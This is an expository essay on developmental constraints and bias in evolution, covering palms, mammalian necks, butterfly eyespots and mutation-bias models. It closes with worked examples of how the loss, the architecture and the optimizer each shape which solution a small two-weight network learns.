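The scope of this constraint is easy to overstate. Palms belong to the monocotyledons, a group that also includes grasses and lilies. Crozier (1987), in *Selection, Adaption and Evolution*, explains the unusual construction of palms by saying that monocotyledons lack the secondary strengthening of other trees. But dragon trees and yuccas are monocotyledons too, and they thicken through a different layer of dividing cells, which adds new bundles of conducting tissue. Anatomists have also found a similar layer in four species of palm. Botanists had believed for about a century that palm stems thickened only through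 the enlargement and scattered division of existing cells. In the one tall species of the four, the layer appeared at the base of young stems but not at breast height in an adult. These findings make the difference between palms and trees such as oaks less absolute, though they do not remove it.

We could restate the palm constraint as a rule for any plant: if it cannot keep thickening its stem, it cannot support an ever larger crown. The constraint is still local because only some lineages are unable to keep thickening their stems, and their descendants may escape it. Maynard Smith and colleagues regarded "local" and "universal" as the ends of a continuum, since a constraint may cover a class of animals, a phylum or the whole animal kingdom.

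Proteins show a nearly universal constraint. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can exist in two mirror-image forms, L and D. All existing species build proteins from the L form, although both forms were present early in the history of life. Menser points out that neither a law of physics nor the properties of the materials required this outcome. A constraint can therefore cover all known life because of shared history, and its wide scope does not show how hard it would be to break.

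Resnik (1995), in *Developmental Constraints and Patterns*, tries to reduce such confusion by distinguishing historical from ahistorical constraints, local from universal ones, and passive from active ones. The law of the lever is universal and ahistorical, the L form of amino acids is universal but historical, and the palm's trunk is local and historical. A constraint that physics imposes only on large animals would be local and ahistorical. A passive constraint only closes off some evolutionary changes, while an active one also pushes evolution towards others.

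### Four overlapping causes

In *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints* (2011), Andreas Wagner classifies constraints by cause as physicochemical, selective, genetic or developmental. He uses the broader term "evolutionary constraint", which covers selection as well as the production of variants.

Large animals need a circulatory system for physicochemical reasons. Nutrients can reach the cells of a tiny animal by diffusion, but the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. Diffusing ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long, so above a certain size an animal needs some way to pump nutrients around its body.

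One-eyed zebrafish illustrate a selective constraint. Development can produce them, since researchers can make mutants with a single central eye, but they are absent from rivers because they die. Fruit flies provide a possible example of a genetic constraint, because mutations readily alter wing shape and eye form in *Drosophila subobscura* but not in its relative *Drosophila melanogaster*. Wagner's example of a developmental constraint is the order in which salamanders lose toes.

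These causes are often hard to separate. In the 1980s, researchers screened thousands of mutant fruit flies and found only a few kinds of change in the number, orientation and identity of the body's segments. Some embryos lacked several consecutive segments, and others lacked every other one. The shortage of variants might come from the particular genes involved, from the way segments form, or from the physics of molecules diffusing through the embryo. Past selection for a constant number of segments might also have stabilized their development. The constraint is probably local whatever its cause, because other arthropods vary more in segment number.

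Wagner argues that all four causes ultimately depend on how phenotypes form from genotypes. He develops the argument with systems simpler than embryos, including proteins, whose folding corresponds to development. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, since each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. A single substitution changes one of the 100 positions to one of 19 other amino acids, so it can reach only 1,900 other sequences. Many of those produce the same phenotype as the original, so nearly all other phenotypes are out of reach in one step.

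But proteins with the same phenotype form large connected networks, in which each sequence differs from its neighbours by one substitution. A population can move through such a network without changing its phenotype, and one further substitution may then produce a phenotype that was previously out of reach. A constraint can therefore be local to a single genotype, and may disappear after several substitutions that leave the phenotype unchanged.

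This account works well for genetic constraints, because how proteins fold determines which phenotypes lie near each sequence. It explains less about selective constraints. Development determines that a certain mutation gives a zebrafish one eye, but that alone doesn't explain why the fish dies.

### Rare variants and impossible ones

We can express the strength of a constraint as a probability. Let *r* be the chance that a new individual has a certain variant. An absolute limit means *r* is zero. A bias against the variant means *r* is above zero but below a chosen baseline.

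A single confirmed case is enough to disprove an absolute limit, but a failure to find any cases does not prove one. If individuals are independent, the chance of finding no cases among *n* of them is

P(no cases) = (1 − r)ⁿ

For large *n*, the chance of never seeing a variant that arises at rate *r* among *n* mutants is 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. If researchers examine 10,000 mutants and never see the variant, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten billion births would still produce three million cases. To lower the bound to one in ten billion, they would have to examine about 30 billion mutants without finding the variant. The same arithmetic applies to 10,000 training runs of a neural network that never reach a particular solution.

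The rate may also depend on which population the researchers sample. Suppose a variant requires two mutations, each of which arises independently in 1 birth in 100,000. The variant will arise in 1 birth in 10 billion. If half of another population already carries one of the mutations, the variant will arise there in about 1 birth in 200,000. That rate is 50,000 times as high, although the rules of development are the same in both populations.

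A very low rate can have the same practical effect as a limit. If a variant arises once in a million births, a population with 1,000 births per generation will produce it about once every 1,000 generations, while a population with ten million births will produce it about ten times per generation. The bias is equally strong in both, but only the small population is likely to die out or adapt in some other way before the variant appears.

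A gap between living forms can be equally hard to interpret. Pocket gophers and kangaroo rats have fur-lined cheek pouches that open on the outside of the face, whereas related rodents have pouches inside the mouth. No living member of the group has both kinds. The sheet of cells that forms the pouches may be unable to fold both ways in the same animal, or animals with both kinds may arise very rarely or feed poorly. Menser cites the view that having both would be difficult for development as well as for function.

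A count alone therefore cannot show that a rate is exactly zero. A physical law can show it, as with levers, and so can checking every possibility. For example, researchers can show that no sequence folds into a certain RNA shape, provided their folding rules are right. For most organs, biologists have neither such a law nor a complete list of genotypes.

Crozier gives wheels as an example of a supposed limit that turned out not to be one. People had generally believed that wheels are rare among higher organisms because they cannot evolve. LaBarbera showed in 1983 that wheels are usually less efficient than other means of transport, and that they have evolved where they are more efficient.

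A form can also be unreachable even if it would work. Crozier's structural explanations include cases where a form is possible but every route to it passes through an impossible intermediate. He adds that structural and adaptive explanations overlap. A clam shell that could not open would kill the clam, and one that opened only slightly would leave it with low fitness. Selection therefore removes forms close to the impossible ones, which makes it harder to find where the limit lies.

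### When organisms break a constraint

Some palms do branch, and Menser thinks Dennett would take such exceptions as a sign that constraints matter little, because selection can overcome them. Maynard Smith and colleagues took the opposite view, considering biases "more consistent with the diversity and unpredictability of evolution" than absolute prohibitions would be.

Suppose two body plans, A and B, would serve a lineage equally well, but development produces A 99 times as often as B. If whichever plan arises first usually becomes established, about 99 lineages in 100 will end up with A. The bias is important even though the occasional lineage ends up with B.

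Selection has exceptions too. It keeps most kangaroos leaping, but tree kangaroos climb. Few biologists would conclude from this that selection has little effect on how kangaroos move, and Menser argues that we should judge developmental constraints by the same standard.

"Breaking" a constraint can refer to several events. A rare variant may arise at its usual low rate and then spread. Development may change so that the variant becomes common. Or development may produce the variant as before, while selection against it weakens.

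Sloths help show why the difference matters. Their development may have changed so that an altered neck no longer brings other defects with it, or selection may have weakened. *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals* (Varela-Lasheras, Bakker and colleagues, 2011) reports that in both sloths and manatees, vertebrae often turn only partly into a neighbouring type, or do so on one side only, and other skeletal abnormalities accompany the change. Mice and humans with abnormal neck counts show similar patterns. The side effects have therefore not entirely disappeared, which fits weaker selection better. However, the skeletons do not show how many sloths with altered necks die before birth.

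Biologists also disagree about why the constraint exists. One explanation is the harmful side effects that Galis and colleagues reported. *Homeotic transformations reflect departure from the mammalian 'rule of seven' cervical vertebrae* describes another, in which the fixed number is a by-product of the evolution of a muscular diaphragm. Any explanation of a local constraint should account for where it does and doesn't apply. The muscular diaphragm is a feature of mammals, so it could explain why the neck varies more in birds and reptiles. The side-effect explanation needs a further reason why those animals can change their necks with less harm.

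### Constraints on combinations of traits

Many constraints restrict how traits combine without making any one trait impossible. For example, Wagner notes that across many species, metabolic rate is proportional to body mass raised to roughly the power 0.75. An animal 16 times as heavy as another therefore tends to use energy only about 8 times as fast.

Quantitative genetics, which studies the inheritance of measurable traits such as height, offers a way to calculate the effect of such links. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, review models based on an equation from Russell Lande:

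Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average of each trait after one generation. The selection vector β points in the direction in which fitness rises most steeply. The matrix **G** contains the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance between each pair of traits. When two traits have a positive covariance, genes that increase one tend to increase the other.

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Selection favours an increase in the first and an equal decrease in the second, so β is (1, −1). The responses are

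first trait: 1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1

second trait: 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −0.1

Selection to increase both traits, with β equal to (1, 1), would change each by 1.9, or 19 times as much. The population can evolve in either direction, but much more slowly when the traits have to move apart. *How much can the orientation of G's eigenvectors tell us* classifies this kind of bias as a genetic constraint when it arises because the same genes, or closely linked ones, affect several traits.

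If the covariance rises to 1, neither trait responds to opposed selection, because the difference between the traits has no genetic variation. Each trait still has as much genetic variation as before, so a breeder who selected on either one alone would get a normal response. With a covariance of 0.99, opposed selection would give a response of 0.01, which a short experiment might not distinguish from zero.

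A zero in this calculation is weaker than a developmental limit, because **G** describes only the variation a population has now. A new mutation that affects only one of the traits would let them diverge. If development could not produce such a mutation, the zero would last as long as development stayed the same.

Low variance can also have the same consequence as no variance. In the models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, a population follows an optimum that moves steadily as the environment changes. The fastest change the population can survive is proportional to its genetic variance, other things being equal. With a covariance of 0.9, it could keep up with an optimum moving in the (1, 1) direction about 19 times as fast as with one moving in the (1, −1) direction. If the optimum moves faster than the population can follow, the population dies out even though it could have evolved in the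 required direction.

The earlier experiment on butterfly eyespots made one eyespot larger and another smaller. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compared how eyespot size and colour, the balance between the black and gold rings, respond to selection. The genetic correlation between a pair of eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour, so we might expect the two traits to respond similarly. For each trait, the researchers selected some lines for the same change in both eyespots and other lines for opposite changes.

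After ten generations, the sizes of the two eyespots had changed about as readily in opposite directions as in the same direction, relative to the strength of selection. Averaged over the lines, the colours had changed only about a sixth as readily in opposite directions, and in some lines this response was statistically indistinguishable from zero. No new combinations of one blacker and one more golden eyespot appeared.

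The difference probably comes from how eyespots develop. The centre of each eyespot releases a signal whose strength largely determines the eyespot's size, and the wing can control each centre separately. The surrounding cells turn black or gold depending on thresholds in their response to the signal, and the same thresholds seem to apply across much of the wing. Allen and colleagues tested this by damaging the wing between two normal eyespots, which makes an extra one form. Its colours differed between the blacker and more golden lines, so selection had changed the response even in a region that normally has no eyespot.

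This does not show that opposite changes in colour are impossible. The four lines selected for such changes included about 800 measured butterflies in the tenth generation. By the earlier formula, finding no new combination among them excludes only rates above about 4 in 1,000. The genetic correlation is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 0.98 would be only two standard errors above the estimate. The measurements are therefore compatible with either a moderate bias or something very close to a limit. Evidence from related species supports a strong constraint, because the eyespots on one wing surface may differ in size but tend to share the same balance of colours.

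### Scope and strength together

Because scope and strength are independent, they give four combinations.

| | Bias | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Chemicals that react and spread through tissue readily produce bands of pigment | No change in a limb's proportions can increase both its force and its speed |
| Local | Palms seldom branch | No sequence of a given length folds into certain RNA shapes |

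The pigment bands are an example of a bias because the process that forms them makes some patterns easy to produce without ruling out others. Similar bands occur on the snail shells, feathers and fur of distantly related animals. The RNA example holds only for chains of a particular length and only if the folding rules are correct.

Local absolute limits are harder to find in whole organisms. Wagner lists several traits that appear to be completely absent from a group, such as live birth in birds and photosynthesis in higher animals. These are candidates for that cell of the table, but the absence of known cases does not show that their rate of production is zero.

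Richardson and Chipman see conceptual problems with the ideas of universal constraints, forbidden forms and broken constraints. They propose that constraints concern relative frequency, which makes exceptions less puzzling. Suppose we would expect 30 of 100 lineages to make a certain change, but only 2 do. The change is then 15 times rarer than expected. If we discover a third lineage that made it, the figure falls to 10. Finding the third case lowers our estimate of the constraint's strength, and the constraint still holds.

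This approach suits local constraints such as those on palms and mammalian necks, where exceptions are part of the evidence. It is less suited to physical limits, which can be derived without surveying species. For example, it follows from the law of the lever that a longer limb cannot deliver both more speed and more force from the same muscle.

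## Bias as a positive influence on the direction of evolution

A bias against some variants is also a bias towards the others. Suppose that in every million births, mutations lengthen the legs of 10 animals and shorten the legs of 10 more. If a change in development cuts the short-legged births from 10 to 1, the share of new variants with long legs rises from 50 to 91 percent, although the number of long-legged animals stays the same. The change hinders adaptation if short legs would be better, but makes the better outcome more likely if long legs would be better.

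Biologists now use the term "developmental bias" more often than "developmental constraint." According to *How are biology concepts used and transformed*, the older term misleadingly suggests that development always prevents variation.

### From constraint to bias

Soil-dwelling centipedes have from 27 to 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, but always an odd number of pairs, as Arthur and Falkenberg discuss in *Developmental bias*. The venom claws behind the head are modified legs, and including them makes the total even. This fits a model in which the embryo makes its segments two at a time. We could say that development prevents even numbers of leg pairs or that it drives centipedes towards odd ones, and Arthur regards these as the same fact. Selection against even numbers could also explain the pattern, but he thinks that explanation makes little sense.

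Gould had defended a positive meaning of "constraint" by pointing out that people once said they felt constrained to speak, meaning compelled. Arthur thought that usage had been out of use too long to revive. In *Developmental drive* (Arthur, 2001), he used "drive" for a bias in favour of certain changes, "constraint" for a bias against others, and "developmental bias" for both. He was partly concerned with persuasion, since "natural selection" sounds positive and biologists who defended something called "constraint" started at a disadvantage. He has since said that drive and constraint are not such straightforward opposites.

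Amundson, in *Why are developmental constraints “constraints”?*, asked why biologists spoke of developmental constraint rather than "developmental enablement". He answered that the metaphor of constraint came from the dominant theory. Evolutionists pictured selection as a force that drove populations uphill on a landscape whose height represented fitness. Selection already supplied the movement, so the simplest way to include development was as something that resisted that movement.

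Some biologists already saw constraint as a positive influence in the 1980s. Brigandt examined the published discussions of the 1981 Dahlem Conference on evolution and development, where one group reported that whenever someone mentioned a constraint, someone else reinterpreted it as an "evolutionary opportunity". For example, the five-part symmetry of starfish and their relatives severely limits their body form, but they have still diversified extensively. Animal cells depend on contact with other cells to divide and migrate, which restricts each cell but also makes tissues possible.

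Brigandt also cites Günter Wagner's argument that developmental constraints can help complex structures evolve by making their parts vary together. For instance, if longer upper jaws usually come with longer lower jaws, a lineage can evolve a longer bite without two separate changes. Biologists now discuss such cases as examples of evolvability, the ability to generate heritable variation in viable organisms. Brigandt considers evolvability and developmental constraint two aspects of one phenomenon, and he thinks the change of vocabulary is largely rhetorical.

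### How a bias in supply changes the outcome

Arthur observed in 2001 that even neo-Darwinians widely accepted that drive and constraint exist. The controversial claim, which new vocabulary could not settle, was that they could powerfully influence the direction of evolution.

The main objection came from a calculation by Fisher and Haldane. Suppose mutation produces a harmful variant at rate *u* per generation, and selection removes it with strength *s*. In the simplest case, its frequency settles at about *u*/*s*. If *u* is 1 in 100,000 and *s* is 0.01, only one organism in 1,000 has the variant. Mutation rates are usually far lower than selection coefficients, so mutation looked like a weak force that selection would easily overcome. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, reports that critics later complained that the 1985 paper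 on developmental constraints described biases without giving a mechanism by which they could affect evolution.

*Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (Yampolsky and Stoltzfus, 2001) presents a model with two possible beneficial variants. Neither exists yet, and the less beneficial one arises more often. Each variant is a local peak, meaning that no further single mutation would improve on it.

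Suppose the fitter variant has an advantage of 0.02 and a mutation rate of 1 in a million, while the other has an advantage of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, so it arises ten times as often. A beneficial mutant's chance of becoming established is only about twice its advantage (2*s*). For a population of 1,000, this gives the following figures.

| | Fitter variant | Less fit variant |
|---|---|---|
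| Advantage | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average time between new mutants | 1,000 generations | 100 generations |
| Chance that each becomes established | 4% | 2% |
| Average time until one succeeds | 25,000 generations | 5,000 generations |

In general, a population of size *N* produces *Nu* new mutants of a given type per generation, so successful ones arise at a rate of 2*Nus*. Dividing the rate for the less fit variant (2) by the rate for the fitter one (1) gives the odds that the less fit variant takes over:

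odds = (u₂ / u₁) × (s₂ / s₁) = 10 × 0.5 = 5

The less fit variant therefore wins about five times in six. If both arose equally often, it would win only one time in three. *Climbing Mount Probable* (Stoltzfus and Yampolsky, 2009) calls the process "first come, first served". The fitter variant usually loses because it arises after the other has already spread.

The effect persists under stronger selection. If both advantages double, their ratio stays the same, and so do the odds. Stoltzfus simulated a population of 1,000 and raised the larger advantage from 0.001 to 0.2, keeping it at twice the smaller one. The bias in outcomes hardly changed. If mutation and selection were simply opposing forces, stronger selection should have reduced the influence of mutation.

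The model also applies when development, rather than mutation, makes the supply uneven. In the genetic code, for example, three DNA letters specify each amino acid, and GAT specifies aspartate. Two single-letter changes to GAT produce glutamate, but only one produces valine. Even if every change to the DNA is equally likely, glutamate will arise twice as often as valine. Similarly, if mutations in any of four genes produce one wing shape and a mutation in only one gene produces another, the first shape will arise four times as often. This is like counting genotypes, but including only those one mutation away from the present genotype.

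### When the effect fades

The result depends on beneficial mutations being rare. With the same mutation rates, a population of one million would produce a successful mutant of the less fit type about every 5 generations and one of the fitter type about every 25. A variant with a 1 percent advantage takes more than a thousand generations to spread through a population that size, so the fitter variant has plenty of time to arise and replace it. A much stronger bias could still matter. If the less fit variant arose 1,000 times as often as the fitter one, a successful mutant of the fitter type would appear only about once every 2,500 generations.

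*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag et al., 2023) describes simulations of protein adaptation that measured this decline on a scale from 0, where mutation bias has no effect, to 1, where it has its full proportional effect. The effect was close to 1 when population size multiplied by mutation rate was about 0.0001. Most of the fall towards 0 happened as this product rose from 0.01 to 1.

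The bias also loses its influence if both variants are already present. When Stoltzfus and Yampolsky simulated a population of 10,000 that began with 50 copies of each variant, mutation bias had essentially no effect, because selection acted on both from the start and nearly always established the fitter one.

Stoltzfus compares the two situations to a buffet and a sushi conveyor belt. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes the cherry pie. The customer would end up with apple pie only if there were no cherry pie at all, so only an absolute limit matters. On a conveyor belt that carries five salmon dishes for every tuna dish, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because each dish requires a separate decision as it passes.

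The founders of the modern synthesis assumed that populations had enough existing variation to meet any challenge. If that assumption holds, they were right to dismiss quantitative biases, so much of the dispute is about how often it holds.

Over many steps, the effect of a bias depends on the fitness landscape. If the landscape has a single peak, a bias changes the path the population takes but not where it ends up, as with optimizers on a bowl-shaped loss. On a rugged landscape, a bias can affect which peak the population reaches. Stoltzfus simulated a gene in which mutations towards the DNA letters G and C were more common than mutations away from them. Although every change that spread was beneficial, the protein gradually gained more of the amino acids whose codes are rich in G and C.

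### Experiments with biased mutation

Experiments on microbes have confirmed the central prediction. Two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* adapted differently after losing the ability to move. The first acquired the same mutation in the gene *ntrB* more than 95 percent of the time, while the second acquired mutations in various genes. Cano and colleagues report that Horton and others traced the difference to a hotspot, a site where the surrounding DNA makes a particular mutation unusually frequent. The researchers removed the hotspot from the first strain and created it in the second, without altering the gene's protein. The first strain stopped relying on the *ntrB* mutation and the second began to. Because the researchers changed little except the mutation rate, this is strong evidence that the rate caused the difference.

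Another experiment compared the effects of mutation and selection numerically. MacLean and others grew 284 cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with the antibiotic rifampicin and found 35 mutations that made the bacteria resistant. They measured mutation rates for 11 of these, and the highest was about 30 times the lowest. The fitness advantages were all large, so the mutants' chances of becoming established varied only about twofold, from 0.45 to 0.83. As the model predicts, mutations with higher rates tended strongly to evolve more often, and the two most common mutations were only average in fitness.

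Bacteria in such experiments usually start with little variation, which favours the effect, but there is also evidence from nature. DNA mutations that swap chemically similar letters, called transitions, tend to occur more often than other single-letter changes, called transversions. Stoltzfus and McCandlish collected 231 natural cases in which separate lineages had adapted through the same genetic change. Transitions were two to three times as common as expected without a mutation bias. Stoltzfus and Norris found little difference between the fitness effects of the two types, although biologists had often explained the frequency of transitions by supposing that they do less harm to proteins.

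### Bias in adaptive radiations

These studies concern biases in mutation. The evidence that development steers evolution over millions of years is less direct, and much of it comes from adaptive radiations, in which one lineage rapidly splits into many species with different ways of life. For example, the cichlid fish of Lake Victoria produced more than 500 species in roughly 10,000 years. In *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (2024), Stansfield and Parsons argue that developmental bias helps explain such speed.

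Those who see bias as a positive influence rely partly on the "line of least resistance", the combination of traits with the most genetic variation. In the earlier example of two traits that each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, this line runs towards an increase, or a decrease, in both. If selection favours an increase in the first trait only, Lande's equation predicts that the second will increase by 0.9 for every increase of 1 in the first. The population therefore evolves close to the line of least resistance, even though selection favours a change in only one trait.

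Sticklebacks appear to have evolved along their line of least resistance for at least 4 million years, and rodents appear to have followed theirs for 6.5 million years before diverging from it. One study in the review found that evolution was three to four times slower when selection and the line of least resistance pointed in different directions. But there are counterexamples, and the line can change as selection and drift alter a population's genetic variation.

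Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, estimated the developmental bias in insect wing shape. This bias predicted how individuals differ, what effects mutations have and how species diverged over about 60 million years. They conclude that when genetic variation matches divergence, constraints on adaptation need not be the only cause.

The match may mean that development directed the wings' evolution, or that selection repeatedly favoured the same kinds of change and gradually altered development to produce them more readily. Stansfield and Parsons think development and selection influence each other, but they acknowledge that the evidence for long-term effects of developmental bias is only tentative. They propose inducing mutations in several species of a radiating group and checking whether the resulting changes resemble the differences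 between species. A resemblance would strengthen the case for bias, although past selection could still have shaped that bias.

### Why selection is still necessary

Sceptics reply that a bias in the supply of variants does not by itself change a population, because a variant that arises often will remain rare unless selection or drift spreads it. Svensson argued in 2022 that selection increases fitness and drives variants to fixation, and that mutation bias is unlikely to overpower it. He expected mutation bias to matter only under restrictive conditions, such as small populations, high mutation rates, weak selection or little existing variation.

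Cano, Couce and colleagues, in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, deny that anyone in the debate thinks mutation pressure drives variants to fixation. But they reject the idea that mutation must overpower selection to matter. They write, "Mutation samples from the possible, selection from the actual." In the model, selection spreads the less fit variant because it is better than what the population already has, and cannot favour the fitter alternative because it does not yet exist.

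The reply refutes the claim that selection must be weak or mutation rates high, since the model works with strong selection and low rates. Svensson's point about existing variation is stronger, because the model's simulations support it. Many animal and plant traits, such as body size, depend on numerous genes and already vary a great deal. How often their evolution must wait for new mutations is an empirical question, and Cano and colleagues grant that the importance of these biases is largely unexplored above the molecular level.

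### Whether bias favours adaptation

Both sides accept that biases exist, and the bacterial experiments show that mutation bias can affect which variants spread, but neither point implies that bias helps organisms adapt. In the model, a tenfold bias can help or hinder adaptation, depending on which variant it favours. When the two variants arise equally often, the fitter one wins two times in three, and the average gain in fitness is 1.67 percent. If the less fit variant arises ten times as often, the average gain falls to 1.17 percent. If the fitter variant arises ten times as often, it wins 20 times in 21, and the average gain rises to 1.95 percent.

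Bias also affects the speed of adaptation, and the effect depends on which mutation rate has changed. Suppose the less fit variant's mutation rate rises tenfold while the fitter variant's stays the same. The population will then adapt in a quarter of the time on average, though usually to a lower peak. If the bias instead arises because the fitter variant's mutation rate has fallen, the population will take longer to adapt and tend to gain less.

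Dingle and colleagues say that the bias towards certain RNA structures, too, could count as a developmental drive that aids adaptation only if the favoured structures have advantages. Structures from random sequences withstand mutations better, on average, than structures picked with equal probability from all those possible. They also have fewer stems, the sections in which the chain pairs with itself. These properties may be adaptive, but their frequency among random sequences does not show that they raise fitness.

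A bias could favour adaptation more often than chance would suggest if past selection had shaped it. Stansfield and Parsons point to models in which the evolution of gene networks is mathematically equivalent to a simple form of learning in neural networks. In these models, selection strengthens useful interactions between genes, so later mutations tend to produce forms like those that succeeded before. Some *Pheidole* ants may retain the capacity to produce a form from their evolutionary past. Researchers induced several species to produce an unusually large "supersoldier" caste, although their lineages had apparently not used that developmental pathway for 45 to 60 million years. This capacity would help only if conditions again favoured supersoldiers, and the experiment did not test whether supersoldiers would benefit the species that no longer produce them.

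## Loss, architecture and optimizer as three sources of preference in training

The solution a network learns can depend on the loss, the architecture and the optimizer, just as the form that evolves can depend on selection and development. A model with two weights can show how each of the three can favour one solution over another, because we can calculate where its training will end.

### One loss, several end points

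Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2, and the right answer is 5. The loss is the squared error:

L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss, so the loss is the same at (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). But for the new input (2, 1), the weights (1, 2) give 4 and the weights (0, 2.5) give 2.5.

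The gradient is

∇L = 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

The error in brackets shrinks during training, but the slope for *w*₂ is always twice the slope for *w*₁, so gradient descent adds 2 to *w*₂ for every 1 it adds to *w*₁. From (0, 0) it can reach only points of the form (*t*, 2*t*). Zero loss requires *t* + 4*t* = 5, so training ends at (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves the remaining error. The first three steps lead to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75).

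From (3, 0), gradient descent moves through points of the form (3 + *t*, 2*t*). Zero loss requires 3 + 5*t* = 5, so *t* is 0.4 and training ends at (3.4, 0.8). In both cases, gradient descent moves at right angles to the line of zero-loss solutions and reaches the solution nearest its starting point.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope, so it changes every weight by the same amount. It is a simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) uses it as a stand-in for Adam for this reason. From (0, 0), sign descent passes through points of the form (*t*, *t*). Zero loss requires 3*t* = 5, so it ends at (5/3, 5/3) if the steps shrink near the end to keep it from jumping back and forth across the line.

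The version of coordinate descent considered here changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. That is always *w*₂, so *w*₁ stays at zero and training ends at (0, 2.5). The loss and the model are the same in all four runs, so only the start and the update rule can explain the different results.

### A preference in the loss

We can also make the loss itself favour one point on the line by adding a small penalty on the size of the weights:

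L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

At the minimum, the slope of the penalty must cancel the slope of the squared error. The slope of the error is a multiple of (1, 2), and the slope of the penalty is a multiple of the weights, so the weights must also be a multiple of (1, 2). That multiple is 5/(5 + λ). If λ is 0.01, the minimum is at (0.998, 1.996). Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent all approach this point from any start if they run for long enough with suitable steps.

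Training runs may need many steps to get close to the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent halves its distance from the line at every step, but it takes about 700 steps to halve its distance from the minimum along the line. A run that starts at (3, 0) and stops after 50 steps will be near (3.3, 0.9). Its position would still depend mostly on where it started, although the loss is lowest at a point far away.

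*Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) compares such penalties to the direct fitness costs of maintaining complex structures, and distinguishes them from preferences that emerge from the dynamics of learning. Which kind a preference is can depend on a detail of the code. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights slightly at each update instead of penalizing them in the loss. If sign descent does the same in our example, the shrinkage pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, while the sign steps push both weights back equally. The two effects balance only where the weights are equal, so training ends at about (5/3, 5/3) from any start, rather than near (1, 2) as it does when the penalty is in the loss.

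### A preference in the architecture

Now remove the penalty and write each weight as a difference of two squares:

w₁ = u₁² − v₁²  and  w₂ = u₂² − v₂²

The model can still compute the same functions, because a difference of squares can equal any number. It is equivalent to a simple two-layer network. Training now adjusts the four numbers *u*₁, *v*₁, *u*₂ and *v*₂, which all start at a small value α, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ start at zero.

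The slope of the loss with respect to *u*₁ is 2*u*₁ times its slope with respect to *w*₁. With very small steps, *u*₁ therefore grows in proportion to its current size, as money does under compound interest. The slope for *w*₂ is twice as steep, so *u*₂ grows at twice the rate. By the time *u*₁ has grown by a factor of *k*, *u*₂ has grown by *k*², and *v*₁ and *v*₂ have shrunk by the same factors. This gives

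w₁ = α²(k² − 1/k²)  and  w₂ = α²(k⁴ − 1/k⁴)

Training stops when w₁ + 2w₂ reaches 5. If α is 0.01, this happens at a *k* of about 12.6, with weights of about (0.016, 2.49). A twofold difference in slope has produced a more than hundredfold difference in the size of the weights. Training ends near (0.16, 2.42) if α is 0.1, near (0.92, 2.04) if α is 1, and almost exactly at (1, 2) if α is 10. So with a tiny starting value, plain gradient descent approaches the same point as coordinate descent did in the original model.

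Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved this for any number of weights. If training reaches zero loss, it ends at the perfect solution that minimizes an α-dependent function of the weights. For large α this function behaves like the sum of the squared weights, and for small α like the sum of their absolute values. On our line, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares and (0, 2.5) the smallest sum of absolute values.

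The starting scale α may have to be extremely small for training to reach the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the training inputs were 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, that solution would be about (0, 4.55), but training from α = 0.01 would only reach about (1.30, 3.36). Woodworth and colleagues show that α may need to be exponentially small, whereas a moderately large α is enough to come close to the smallest sum of squares.

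The difference matters most when few of the inputs are relevant. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs and only 5 affect the right answer. Minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values and minimizing the sum of their squares both give solutions that fit the training data perfectly. But the first can give good predictions from a number of examples proportional to 5 × log 1,000, or about 35, while the second needs a number proportional to 1,000.

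### How the three sources interact

| Model and loss | Optimizer | Start (*w*₁, *w*₂) | End point | Answer for inputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Original | Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 7.6 |
| Original | Sign descent | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 |
| Original | Coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | Any of the three | Any | (0.998, 1.996) | 3.99 |
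| Differences of squares, α = 0.01 | Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.52 |

A solution near (1, 2) could come from a penalty or from gradient descent starting at zero. A solution near (0, 2.5) could come from the optimizer or the architecture. We cannot identify the cause from the trained weights alone, so we have to change one source while keeping the others fixed.

Even then, the effect of one source can depend on the others. If sign descent trains the differences of squares, *u*₁ and *u*₂ grow by equal amounts, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ stay equal and training still ends at (5/3, 5/3). The new architecture favours (0, 2.5) only with an optimizer, such as gradient descent, whose steps depend on the size of the slopes.

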